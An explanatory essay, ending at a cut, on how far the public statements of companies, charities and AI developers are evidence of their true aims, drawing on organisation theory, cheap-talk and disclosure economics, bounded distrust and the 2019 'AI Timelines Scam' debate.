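# Whether public statements by powerful organisations are evidence of their true aims, and the case for transparency

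## What is an organisation's true aim, and what counts as evidence of it?

Companies, governments and charities publish a great deal about themselves in charters, annual reports, speeches, pledges and warnings, and they gain when people believe them. A company can expect lighter rules if regulators accept its account of its motives, and a charity can expect more money if donors accept its account. Anyone who wants to predict what such an organisation will do next has to decide how much weight to give its statements as evidence.

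An organisation's stated aim is what it says it is trying to achieve. Its true aim is the one that guides its choices when it has to give something up, whether or not anyone has stated that aim. The two may well be the same, but outsiders find it hard to tell whether they are, because most of the evidence about the true aim is inside the organisation. Transparency is outsiders' ability to learn what an organisation does, knows and decides, beyond what it chooses to announce.

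The problem is old, but it is especially pressing in artificial intelligence, where the few companies that build the most capable models describe their own products as potentially dangerous and ask the public to trust them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit and says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most of what people can do) benefits all of humanity. Former OpenAI employees started Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021 and present it as a company built around safety. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is Google's AI laboratory.

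Safety organisations (research bodies, funders and campaign groups that work to reduce risks from AI) also make public claims, and have donors and reputations to look after. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns that superhuman AI could kill everyone and argues for stopping its development. METR, a non-profit, measures what new models can do without human help. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, has funded much of the field's work. PauseAI organises protests to halt the training of more powerful models.

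### Official goals and daily work

In 1961 the American sociologist Charles Perrow supplied the standard terms for the gap between stated and true aims, using hospitals as the main case. Perrow complained that too many researchers took official statements of goals at face value (quoted on Quotewise). Official goals, which Perrow called "purposely vague and general", are the purposes that an organisation sets out in its charter, annual reports and public statements. They leave out how the organisation chooses among the many ways of reaching a goal, which of several goals comes first, and what the groups inside it want for themselves. Operative goals are the ends that the organisation's actual operating policies serve. To find unofficial goals, Perrow suggested listening to how people finish a sentence like "The trouble with this place is everyone is so concerned with". If they name something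 other than patient care, teaching or research, some group is using the hospital for another purpose.

Official goals stay vague because vagueness is useful. Kerr (1975), writing about institutions that reward the behaviour they hope to discourage, gives the example "All Americans are entitled to health care." Almost nobody objects to that, but people do object to an operative version, which would have to specify where the money comes from. Management courses still teach that the two kinds of goal serve different functions. UNC's *SOCI110 Module 2*, for example, says that official goals provide legitimacy, while operative goals direct staff and guide decisions.

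An official goal is rarely false. OpenAI's mission, for example, is compatible with both launching a model next week and testing it for another year, so someone who knows only the mission can't tell which to expect.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, explained how the gap Perrow described between stated and actual aims can open without anyone at the top planning it. Law, professional opinion and public expectation prescribe what a proper school, hospital or firm looks like. An organisation that lacks the prescribed parts looks negligent, whatever it produces, so it adds them. Companies create safety departments and put up No Smoking signs, which protect them from charges of negligence even if nobody enforces the rule. They also commission economic analyses that perhaps no one reads or believes, and managers whose plans fail can later cite these as proof of prudence.

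These parts often interfere with the work or conflict with one another. The organisation copes by decoupling, keeping the formal structure while letting daily work proceed independently of it. Managers leave the work to professionals. Goals become "ambiguous or vacuous", and performance data become hard to see. A hospital, for example, counts the patients it treats but tries not to look at how many it cures. Since a serious inspection would expose the gap between the structure and the work, inspection becomes ceremonial, and accreditors and boards of trustees mostly go along with it.

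This theory does not require anyone to be lying. Staff and outsiders assume that everyone acts in good faith, and committed staff work hard behind the scenes to make things work. Meyer and Rowan call the resulting confidence "in no way fraudulent". By the same logic, the people in a company's safety department could mean every word they publish and still have no influence on what the company launches.

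Their paper is a set of propositions with illustrations, and it ends by listing studies that others might run, so it can't show how common decoupling is. It does suggest where to look for it. Ceremony matters more, and efficiency less, in a school than in a car company, because customers and governments can inspect a car more easily than a school's output. For now, the safety of an AI model seems much closer to a school's output than to a car in how easily outsiders can inspect it.

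### Whether there is one aim to find

Perrow's hospitals already contained groups with goals of their own. Richard Cyert and James March went further in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963): "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not." On their view, a firm is a coalition whose members want different things, and the executive is a political broker. Gibbons (2019), in *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*, notes that much of what the broker offers in return for support takes the form of policy commitments. In his example, a business-school dean might win over a working majority of the faculty by promising to favour some fields over others.

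A public pledge to fund safety research could be a payment of the same sort, made to keep researchers who would otherwise leave. Even a sincere pledge of this kind may last only as long as those researchers have bargaining power. Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues (2018) review decades of research in *Organizational goals* and likewise describe goals as the product of continued bargaining, stressing that they change.

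The people who sign an organisation's mission statement may not be the best ones to ask about its true aim. The Conversation's *What the staff does matters more than what's in an organization's mission* reports a comparison of staff members' accounts with official documents. The consensus among staff was the better guide to action, changed more often than the mission statement, and sometimes differed from what senior leaders thought. Charity Entrepreneurship lists aims that charities pick up beside their mission, including keeping jobs, growing, gaining prestige and making donors feel good. Some of these aims help the mission, but they may come to outrank it.

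The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit take the opposite side from Cyert and March. In *Group Agency* (2011) they argue that some organisations are agents with attitudes of their own. The argument starts from a puzzle about voting, which Moen (2021), in *Eliminating Group Agency*, lays out with bare letters and which is easier to follow with an invented board of three directors:

| | The model is dangerous | If it is dangerous, we should delay | We should delay |
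|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board is inconsistent even though every director is consistent. It could announce that its model is dangerous and that dangerous models call for delay, then launch the model, without any director having lied.

List and Pettit proved that the problem is general. When propositions are connected like these, no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual opinions, always produce complete and consistent group opinions, weigh all members equally, and settle each proposition purely by the votes on it. They would give up the last requirement. The board might, for instance, let the votes on the two premises decide the conclusion. It would then delay, although two of its three directors voted against delay. An observer who only counted opinions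 on delay would wrongly expect the board not to delay, and List and Pettit conclude that one has to treat the board as an agent with a view of its own.

Moen replies that people who foresee this won't vote honestly. Director B opposes delay, and can block it by voting that the model is not dangerous. The board then holds that the model is safe, although two of its three directors believe it isn't. We can explain this only by looking at what Director B wanted. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) instead dispute the proof's conditions. They think these conditions neither describe how groups form judgements nor set a standard that groups ought to meet.

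Moen's point seems the stronger objection to treating corporate statements as the beliefs of a single mind, but it does less to undermine the idea of a true aim. A company's decisions can follow a steady pattern whatever mix of votes and bargains produced them. Calling growth a company's true aim means claiming that growth predicts what the company gives up when its aims conflict. If those choices follow no pattern, the company has no true aim. A pattern might hold for the whole company, for one division, or only for the years when one faction was dominant.

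### Reading aims off results

If an organisation's conduct shows its aims, its results may seem to show them too. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, expressed this as the maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does. He thought it made no sense to credit a system with a purpose that it constantly fails to achieve. In *Systems*, Anil Dash (2024) states the strong form of this view, that one should start by assuming the machine is never broken and was designed to produce exactly the results it does.

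The blogger Scott Alexander objected in April 2025, on Astral Codex Ten, by listing purposes that the maxim would imply. A cancer hospital would exist to cure two-thirds of its patients, the Ukrainian military to get stuck in a stalemate with Russia, and the New York bus system to emit carbon dioxide. But the hospital fails to cure the other third because cancer is hard to treat, the military is stuck because Russia is fighting back, and the buses emit carbon dioxide as a side effect of moving people.

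Many readers defended the maxim, and Scott Alexander answered them a few weeks later in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID* (short for Beer's maxim). The most popular defence was much narrower than the maxim. It held that if a system keeps failing at its stated purpose and nobody changes it, one should consider that it may be succeeding at a hidden one. Alexander agrees, and objects only to a slogan that rules out every other explanation.

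One commenter recalled that Beer's maxim was a retort to clients who defended failing systems by restating what the systems were for. Scott Alexander doubts that people argue this way. His doubt seems hasty, since answering a complaint about results by restating the mission is ordinary public relations.

The exchange produced better tests than the slogan. Scott Alexander's test is to ask which purpose predicts the organisation's next move. A cancer hospital offered a cheap and easy way to raise its cure rate will eventually take it, and will then reject a plan to bring the rate back down to 66%. The purpose "cure as many as possible" predicts both responses, while "cure two-thirds" predicts neither. The commenter Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested asking whether the organisation would change what it does if it could have the good result without the bad one. Alexander found this interesting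 but saw a problem. If a charity could help the poor just as much without paying its chief executive, the board, the donors and the junior staff might agree to that, but the chief executive would not. The answer therefore depends on which members of Cyert and March's coalition decide.

An organisation's results depend not only on what it wants but also on what it is able to do and what others do to stop it. A choice between options that were both really open to it is much clearer evidence of its aims.

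### Aims, promises, forecasts and reports

An organisation's statements also need to be sorted by type. Take an invented announcement: "Safety is our priority. We will publish a test report before every launch. We expect AI to outperform our best researchers within two years. Our latest model passed every test we ran." The first sentence declares an aim, which should be judged by the company's conduct, especially when safety required it to give something up. The second promises a specific act, so anyone can check whether the company did it, although a broken promise doesn't prove that the company meant to break it.

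The sentence about researchers is a forecast, so its honesty doesn't depend on whether it comes true. Waiting two years will test its accuracy, but to judge its honesty, it is more useful to know whether the company's own budgets and plans assume the same thing. The claim about the latest model is a report of fact, which was already true or false when the company made it. Checking it requires the test records and a reader the company does not control.

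In arguments, people confuse an organisation's aims with its promises. A company criticised for dropping a promise will often answer that its aim has not changed, which may be true but does not address the criticism.

A speaker whose conduct doesn't match their words may have lied, which is usually defined as asserting something one believes to be false in order to deceive, though philosophers dispute the details. The speaker may instead have deceived themselves, believing the statement because it was convenient and without considering contrary evidence. Or the speaker may have been honest at the time and later changed their mind. The public record can look identical in all three cases.

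Private records are more likely than public conduct to distinguish a lie from a change of mind or self-deception. A lie tends to leave evidence, from the time of the statement, that the speaker believed otherwise. After a change of mind, the private and public versions agree up to some date and then diverge. Self-deception may leave only questions that nobody asked and evaluations that nobody ordered, much like the avoidance of inspection in Meyer and Rowan's hospitals. In a large organisation, it may also be that the person who wrote the statement never met the person who made the decision. These distinctions matter a great deal for blame but less for predicting next month's launch, since a company that has fooled itself may behave just like one that is fooling everybody else.

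### How far a statement should move a reader

The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, a reader starts out 25% confident that a certain company would put safety before a launch if the two conflicted. That corresponds to a group of 2,000 such companies, of which 500 would put safety first and 1,500 would not.

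Suppose that 500 of 2,000 companies would put safety first. If 95% of those 500 call safety their priority, and so do 90% of the other 1,500, then 1,825 companies make the statement and 475 of them would act on it. A reader who hears a company make the statement should raise the probability that it would put safety first from 25% to only 26%, because companies that would put safety first are barely more likely to make the statement than those that would not.

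If 40% of the companies that would put safety first would at some point hold back a finished product, compared with 10% of the others, that is 200 of the 500 companies in the first group and 150 of the 1,500 in the second. A reader who sees a company do this should therefore raise the probability that it would put safety first from 25% to 57%. The arithmetic is quicker in odds. The reader starts at 1 to 3, multiplies by the likelihood ratio of 4, and ends at 4 to 3.

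The sentence about priorities is weak evidence even if all 475 of the safety-first companies that use it mean it, because companies that would not put safety first use it too. A reader can therefore give it almost no weight without accusing anyone of lying. Its absence is more informative. Only 25 of the companies that would put safety first leave it out, compared with 150 of the rest, so the probability that a company would put safety first drops to 14% if it omits the sentence.

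Holding back a product is stronger evidence because it costs money that an indifferent company would rather not lose. Economists call this the distinction between cheap talk and costly signals. But the strength of the evidence still depends on the 10% figure, because companies also hold products back when they fear a lawsuit or when a rival's launch has made the timing bad. If 30% of the companies that would not put safety first held a product back for reasons like these, the same act would raise the reader's estimate only from 25% to 31%.

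## When can an interested party's words or silence be believed?

How often an insincere company will claim to put safety first depends on what it gains if people believe the claim and what it loses by making it. Economists study this with simple games between a sender who knows something and a receiver who doesn't but has to act. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side could do better by changing only its own. In equilibrium, the sender doesn't systematically fool the receiver, because the receiver knows what the sender wants and allows for it. That is a generous assumption about readers, and it fails in at least one experiment on silence.

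### Talk that costs nothing

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, define cheap talk as claims that can't be verified, don't bind the speaker and cause the speaker no direct loss. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a listener can get rough information from an interested party's cheap talk if the two sides don't want very different things.

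In an invented example, a project manager knows how large a grant a project deserves, on a scale from 0 to 1. The funder knows only that every size is equally likely, and wants to give exactly what the project deserves. The manager wants a grant that is larger than this by a fixed amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual grant and the one it wants, so even the manager doesn't want a grant far larger than the project deserves.

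Suppose each manager wants 0.1 more than their project deserves (b = 0.1). If the funder took every figure at face value, a manager whose project deserved 0.5 would ask for 0.6 and get it. Knowing this, the funder would subtract 0.1, and the manager would then ask for 0.7. The funder therefore cannot trust an exact figure, but a rough range can still be credible, because a manager who claims the next range up may get far more than they want.

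So let the manager say only which of several intervals the truth lies in. A funder who hears an interval does best to grant its midpoint. Now take a project exactly on the border between two intervals, at t. If its manager preferred the upper message, managers just below the border would prefer it too, and would misreport. If its manager preferred the lower message, managers just above would misreport downwards. The manager at the border must therefore be indifferent, which means that the grant they want, t + b, lies halfway between the two on offer. If the lower interval has length L and the upper one has length U, the two grants are t − L/2 and t + U/2, and the point halfway between them is t + (U − L)/4. Setting that equal to t + b gives:

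U = L + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture slides, derives the same rule for the cut-off points. The lengths of the intervals must add up to 1. If there are N intervals and the shortest has length L, then N × L + 2b × N × (N − 1) = 1. Since L must be above zero, only a few intervals fit.

| Bias b | Most messages possible | Cut-offs | Lengths of the intervals | Uncertainty removed |
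|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.13, 0.33, 0.53 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.7 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 (no information) | none | 1 | 0% |

The last column gives the average fall in the variance of the truth after the funder hears the message. With a bias of 0.1, the funder grants 0.15 after the lower message and 0.65 after the upper one. A manager at 0.3, the border between the two messages, wants 0.4, which is 0.25 away from either grant.

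Messages are vaguest when they lean the way the sender wants to push. When b is 0.05, "this project deserves little" narrows the truth to a range of 0.13, while "this project deserves a lot" covers more than half the scale. Enthusiastic claims are vague in this model because nobody would believe more precise ones, whereas Kerr's health-care example suggested that official goals stay vague because people object to specific ones.

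The bias hurts the sender too. Averaged over all projects, a manager with a bias of 0.1 loses about 0.041, compared with 0.01 if they always told the truth and the funder always believed them. A biased sender would therefore commit to honesty if it could, which gives organisations a selfish reason to pay for audits and other checks.

Real announcements are harder to interpret than this, because the funder knows b exactly, whereas someone reading a company's statement usually has to guess the company's bias as well as the truth. Even where informative talk is possible, it may not happen. Every cheap-talk game also has a babbling equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender therefore has no reason to make them informative.

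When a sender wants the same thing whatever the truth is, such as a sale or a licence, a claim along a single scale conveys nothing, because every sender would make the most flattering claim. A comparison can still be informative. Wolitzky gives an example, from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller with two goods and a buyer who will take at most one. The seller earns the same from either, so the buyer can believe a statement about which is better, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same logic, even if a company always wants to look safe, readers might believe it when it says which of its two products is safer. Wolitzky is unsure how robust such results are, because even a slight preference for selling one of the goods may determine what the seller says.

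### Costs, confessions and track records

A sender with a large bias needs more than words to be believed. In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how a costly act can separate senders who would all say the same thing, using education as his main example. Suppose employers can't observe ability but pay an extra $20,000 to people they think able. If a degree costs an able person $10,000 in fees and effort, and a less able person $30,000, only able people will get one. Employers can then infer ability from the degree even if the courses taught nothing. The textbook chapter *Signalling* points out that the outcome is often inefficient, and in this example every able person spends $10,000 just to stand out.

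An action is evidence of sincerity when it burdens an insincere company more than a sincere one. A $10 million donation to safety research costs both the same. It shows that the company thinks a reputation for safety is worth at least that much, but an insincere company may think so too. Giving outsiders a legal right to stop a launch is a better signal, because a company that plans to launch unsafe products has more to lose from it than one that doesn't.

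A statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker if people believe it, can be credible without any such expense because the speaker has no obvious reason to make it falsely. Wolitzky notes that a sender who is biased upwards should be able to "confess" credibly to the lowest value. That possibility also makes babbling less likely. If the funder ignored everybody and always granted 0.5, a manager who wanted 0.1 for a project that deserved nothing would rather confess and get 0.

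It is hard to know what a speaker's interest is. A firm that announces poor profits admits weakness to its lenders, but it also gives its union a reason to ask for less. A reader who thinks only of the lenders will mistake an ordinary bargaining position for a confession. Speakers can also admit a small fault so that people will trust them on something larger, and then the reader has to ask whether the statement as a whole, not just the admission, harms the speaker.

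An interested party can also come to be believed through reputation, though this takes longer. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies a sender whose motives are uncertain and who can show reliability only through actions, by consistently providing accurate and valuable information. This gives a hostile sender a reason to behave like a friendly one for a while. The theory also describes when a hostile sender benefits from exploiting the reputation it has built.

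Suppose a company expects to earn $10 million a year from people's trust for eight more years. A lie that destroyed this trust would lose the company money if it brought in $30 million, but would be profitable if it brought in $200 million. A long record of accuracy on small matters is therefore good evidence that the company is truthful about small matters, but much weaker evidence that it is truthful in the one announcement on which its future depends. A company that is about to close or be sold has less to lose, so smaller lies may tempt it too.

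### Two audiences

Most organisations speak to several groups, and their reasons for honesty differ from group to group. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the sender knows which of two situations holds and speaks to two receivers, who each want to act on the truth. For each receiver in each situation, the model specifies how much the sender gains if that receiver acts on the truth instead of its opposite. A negative gain means that the sender would rather mislead that receiver. A private claim to one receiver can be credible only if the sender's gain from that receiver is not negative in either situation. A public claim reaches both receivers, so the same test applies to the sum of the two gains in each situation.

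One of their examples is a firm that wants bond-raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low, whatever the truth. Suppose that honesty with the bond-raters is worth +3 to the firm when profits are high and −1 when they are low, while honesty with the union is worth −1 and +3. In private, neither has reason to believe the firm. In public, honesty is worth +2 in both situations, because any lie that pleased one audience would cost the firm more with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. It is one of five cases, shown here with invented numbers:

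| Case | Audience A (situation 1, situation 2) | Audience B (situation 1, situation 2) | Total | Where the sender can be credible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | +2, +2 | +1, +1 | +3, +3 | Everywhere |
| One-sided discipline | +3, +3 | +1, −1 | +4, +2 | In private with A, and in public |
| Mutual discipline | +3, −1 | −1, +3 | +2, +2 | Only in public |
| Subversion | +1, +1 | +1, −3 | +2, −2 | Only in private with A |
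| No communication | +1, −2 | +1, −2 | +2, −4 | Nowhere |

A sender with reason to be honest with each of two audiences in private also has reason to be honest with both in public, because the gains from honesty add up. However, a sender with reason to be honest in public may not have reason to be honest with both audiences in private. Public statements also aren't always more truthful than private ones. Someone writing a recommendation letter may be less honest if the candidate will read it, and Farrell and Gibbons think fully public summit meetings could turn into "vacuous posturing".

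Battaglini and Makarov, in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, ran laboratory games in which a sender makes unverifiable claims to one or two audiences. Senders conveyed more information in games where theory allows honest messages than in games where it allows only uninformative ones, and adding a second audience changed communication between the sender and the first. Who else was listening therefore matters when judging a claim by an organisation such as an AI developer, which addresses investors, regulators and recruits.

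An interested party sometimes does best by saying nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion. Each will stay at the firm for an even chance of getting it, but will leave if they learn the other has been chosen. An honest announcement would make one of them leave, so the boss keeps both by staying silent. A government that plans to put a highway through one of two neighbourhoods may likewise say nothing so that residents of both keep investing.

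### How silence unravels

The boss's silence works because the candidates have no reason to think that it favours either of them. Silence is harder to maintain when everybody would agree whether the hidden information is good or bad news, and the sender could prove good news. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes research on cheap talk from research on senders who can withhold information but can't lie about it, as with audited accounts or test results that outsiders can check. In separate papers in 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that such a sender may end up revealing everything.

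Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the example of students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those with 3.8 or more show their grades. An employer will assume that a silent student has the average grade of the rest, 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better to disclose. Once they do, the average for silent students falls to 2.45, and those between 2.45 and 2.9 disclose too. This process, called unravelling, continues until only students with the lowest possible grade have nothing to gain by disclosing.

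In the general proof, readers value each silent party at the average for the silent group. Unless all its members are equally bad, some are better than that average and would gain by disclosing, so the members of a mixed group cannot all stay silent.

The same reasoning applies to omissions from a partial disclosure. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, imagines a salesman whose chart lists a low lifetime cost for one furnace. A buyer who understands unravelling will ask what the chart leaves out and treat the omissions as bad news for that furnace.

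For unravelling to be complete, the sender must have the information, and readers must know that it does. Proof must be easy to provide. The sender must want to push opinion in a single direction, and readers must notice what is missing and be able to respond to it. Organisations rarely meet all these conditions.

### Why some silence survives

In 1985 Ronald Dye dropped the assumption that readers know the sender is informed. Suppose scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and an organisation has no results with probability p, perhaps because it never ran the test. An organisation with no results can't prove that it has none, so one with a low score can keep quiet and pass for it.

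Let T be the score at which publishing and silence are equally good. T has to equal the score that readers expect behind a silence. That expectation is an average over organisations with no results, whose expected score is 50, and organisations hiding scores below T, whose average score is T/2. With evenly spread scores, the equation that Smith gives for Dye's model becomes:

T = [p × 50 + (1 − p) × (T/100) × (T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p) × (T/100)]

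If p is 20%, this simplifies to T² + 50T − 2,500 = 0, and T is about 31. Of 1,000 such organisations, 200 have no results, 247 hide a score below 31, and 553 publish. If an organisation is silent, a reader should therefore think it 55% likely that it is hiding a bad result, which is a good reason for suspicion but well short of proof.

Even a little doubt about whether an organisation has results lets it hide a bad score. If p is the chance that it has none, the equation gives a threshold of 100 × √p ÷ (1 + √p), below which it can stay silent. The threshold is about 18 when p is 5% and about 9 when p is 1%. It never passes the average of 50, because an organisation with an above-average score always gains by showing it. Organisations can hide bad scores this way only because outsiders can't be sure that results exist, so a law that only made them state truthfully whether they had run a test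 would stop silence from protecting them.

Smith thinks Dye's model suits drug trials, where outsiders don't know when results will arrive. It suits earnings forecasts less well, since a firm nearly always knows something about its own earnings.

Organisations can also hide part of their evidence, even if every figure they publish is true. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) considers a sender with a trading record whose start date outsiders don't know. If early returns were low, the sender can drop those years and pretend to have a shorter record. Similarly, a company can publish only the tests that went well if outsiders don't know how many it ran.

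Leaving out a date can serve a similar purpose. *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) models a sender that alone knows how old its information is. If proving the date takes any money or effort, senders with fresh information may still prove it, while those with sufficiently stale information keep quiet. An undated test result may therefore deserve some of the suspicion readers give to a missing one.

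Disclosure costs can keep an organisation quiet even when readers know it has results. Checking a score takes money, and publishing it may help rivals. If disclosure costs the equivalent of c points, the organisation publishes only when its score minus c is at least the score readers would assume from silence. At the threshold score T, this means T − c = T/2, so T = 2c, and a cost of 10 points keeps every organisation scoring below 20 quiet. Readers who know the cost will correctly assume that a silent organisation scored about 10 on average. If there is also a 20% chance that the organisation has no results, the threshold rises to about 42, higher than either the cost or this uncertainty would produce alone.

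Smith's examples of firms staying silent about facts they clearly know include redacted contracts and withheld results for single divisions. Disclosing some good news can also hurt a firm because of how rivals are likely to react. Evidence of strong demand for a product that others could also sell may attract competitors, while evidence of a firm's own technical lead may discourage them. So a firm may have a reason other than bad news for keeping quiet about demand, but that reason is weaker for silence about its own technical progress.

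Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, combine these explanations by giving each firm a random disclosure cost that only the firm knows. If every firm has the same cost, their model reduces to the fixed-cost one. If each firm's cost is either zero or infinite, the model reduces to Dye's, with an infinite cost representing having nothing to disclose. They also show that, contrary to a common belief, a disclosure cost need not produce any silence. If disasters are frequent enough, readers think so badly of silent firms that a moderate cost doesn't stop firms from disclosing.

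Bertomeu and colleagues then fitted the model to managers' earnings forecasts. The estimated costs were high on average and varied a lot between firms. Many of the forecasts contained bad news, which a model with the same cost for every firm can't explain. Smith suggests some motives for volunteering bad news, including a wish to seem forthcoming and a fear that shareholders will sue over a delay. So an organisation that has published bad news before may still be withholding some now, because its costs may differ from one piece of news to the next.

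Unravelling also assumes that every sender wants to move opinion in the same direction. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) points out that this is false in many settings. For example, neither high nor low profits are simply good news for the firm that wants to look rich to bond-raters and poor to its union. Readers can't assume the worst about its silence until they know which audience it cares about more.

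*Withholding Verifiable Information* (2022) examines cases where the audience has only a few possible actions. Suppose a regulator can only approve or refuse a product, and approves any product with an expected score of at least 40. If no company publishes a score, the regulator expects each product to score 50 and approves them all. A company with a score of 90 then gains nothing by proving it, so the regulator can't infer from a company's silence that its score is low.

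Readers may fail to infer bad news from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. Suppose half of all readers assume that a silent organisation has an average score of 50, while the others reason correctly. If organisations care about readers' average opinion of them, any organisation with a score below 33 can stay silent, even if disclosure is free and every organisation has results. This experiment is more worrying for public announcements than the theoretical exceptions are, because most readers of a company's announcement never find out what it left out.

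### Trusting a source within limits

Most statements by organisations fall between cheap talk and proof. The speaker could lie, but some lies would hurt it far more than others. Scott Alexander's essay *Bounded Distrust* (2022) is about how to learn from such a speaker. In his example, a liberal who distrusts Fox News sees it report, with live footage, that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium. Alexander thinks the liberal should believe the report and usually would. Fox may slant its coverage, but inventing a mass shooting would break an unwritten rule and cause a huge scandal.

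Bounded distrust means knowing which kinds of falsehood a source will tell and which it won't. Alexander gives another example, a Washington Post article that portrayed Abraham Lincoln as a friend and admirer of Karl Marx. Apart from the headline, its statements were mostly literally true, but it reported that Marx had written to Lincoln without mentioning that presidents get thousands of letters. A conservative who noticed this could still believe the same newspaper when it reported that nobody had rigged the 2020 election, a claim that every major institution had scrutinised.

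This method also uses silence as evidence. Alexander believes that academic institutions in Sweden discouraged research linking immigrants to crime, but notes that criminologists never jointly declared the link false. Climatologists, by contrast, signed a statement that humans are warming the planet. If experts will shade the truth but won't sign a plainly false statement, we can learn from both what they sign and what they avoid signing. The same test applies to a company that writes "we take testing extremely seriously" when "we tested this model before launch" would have been shorter and more reassuring.

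In *On Bounded Distrust*, Zvi Mowshowitz, whose newsletter then mainly covered the pandemic, accepts Alexander's core idea and agrees that a conspicuous lack of direct statements is often very strong evidence. But Alexander had written that there are lines sources won't cross and that "we all know where they are", to which Mowshowitz answers "I don't even know this." He wrote that the lines seemed to have moved over the previous five years, and that people who felt sure where they were often disagreed with one another.

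Mowshowitz gives reasons that a reader can check one at a time, rather than appealing to common knowledge. Fox's stadium report makes specific physical claims, which others would quickly expose if they were false. Fox would lose more from a mistake than it could gain. The story is against Fox's interest because the channel opposes gun control, there is live footage, and Fox doesn't habitually tell this kind of lie. Together, these reasons make Mowshowitz almost certain that the report is true. If there were no footage and the story came from a channel with a motive to report mass shootings, his estimate would drop to about 95%.

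Mowshowitz and Alexander are close in practice, and Mowshowitz expects that Alexander would judge most such stories almost as he does. Alexander also calls working out the rules a hard skill, and says that people without it may be safer distrusting everything. That concession fits poorly with the claim that everybody knows the rules. Mowshowitz's belief that standards had collapsed by 2022 is harder to assess, because it rests on a broad impression of recent events.

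Mowshowitz's other objection, which doesn't depend on that impression, is that the skill is "anti-inductive", meaning that a pattern tends to stop working once people rely on it: "Where there is trust, there is the temptation to abuse that trust." Once readers learn that a company never issues a false flat denial, such a denial becomes the most valuable lie it could tell. Mowshowitz uses a poker players' joke, the "One Time", to describe the moment when a source sacrifices its credibility for something that matters enough. This is the same idea as Sobel's cashing-in. A rule learned from ten years of routine press releases is therefore a poor guide to a denial that the company issues when its survival is at stake.

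## Does a motive to exaggerate make a claim untrustworthy?

Readers who know what a speaker stands to gain are tempted to treat the claim as false without looking further. People have done this in two disputes about AI. The first began in 2019 and concerned researchers and executives who said AI would soon match human abilities. The second reached a critical point in September 2026 and concerns AI developers who say their own products could kill everyone.

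### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In July 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published "The AI Timelines Scam" on LessWrong, a forum where many people who work on AI safety write. Taylor argued that the field had reasons to give short timelines, or estimates that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be built soon, whether or not they were right. She cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years.

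Money was the most obvious reason to exaggerate. Anyone who asks for a large grant has to claim that the project is worth the money, and an AI project is worth more if AI is close. Taylor's example was the Human Brain Project, whose founder, Henry Markram, predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain by 2019. The European Union put 1.3 billion euros into it, and Taylor wrote that many people already considered it a failure by 2013.

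Fear of a rival can also bring in money. During the Cold War, American officials warned of a "missile gap", a nonexistent Soviet lead in nuclear weapons. Taylor called this a lie by the US Air Force to justify building more weapons, though a commenter pointed out that her reference described failed intelligence and political manipulation, a weaker charge. Her precedent from computing was the Fifth Generation project, which Japan's government began in 1982. It spent about $400 million trying to create AI through massively parallel logic programming, and most people think it failed. Taylor heard similar reasoning in conversations about AI risk, where people said that DeepMind or China would soon build AGI, so "we" had to build it first to make it safe.

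Taylor's last argument was about critics. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in 1965 that the AI techniques of the day could not produce general intelligence, and other researchers shunned him. In 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus pointed out on Twitter that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind today's AI), now seemed to accept limits that Marcus had described years before. Zachary Lipton, an AI professor, replied that Marcus couldn't claim credit for the point. Taylor took this to mean that everybody knew deep learning couldn't reason, and that Marcus's critics were attacking him for saying something they agreed was true.

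This is the weakest part of the essay. Lipton commented that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context, and another commenter explained that researchers were annoyed because Marcus seemed to claim he had said it first. Several of them also held that nobody serious thought AGI was close, which weakens the case for short timelines.

### What a motive does to the odds

Scott Alexander replied in the comments that Taylor had looked for bias on only one side. Suppose someone called the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertising push people to support it. Those pressures are real, but similar ones push other people towards the Republicans, and we can't tell which party has misled more voters without comparing the two. Alexander thought someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines.

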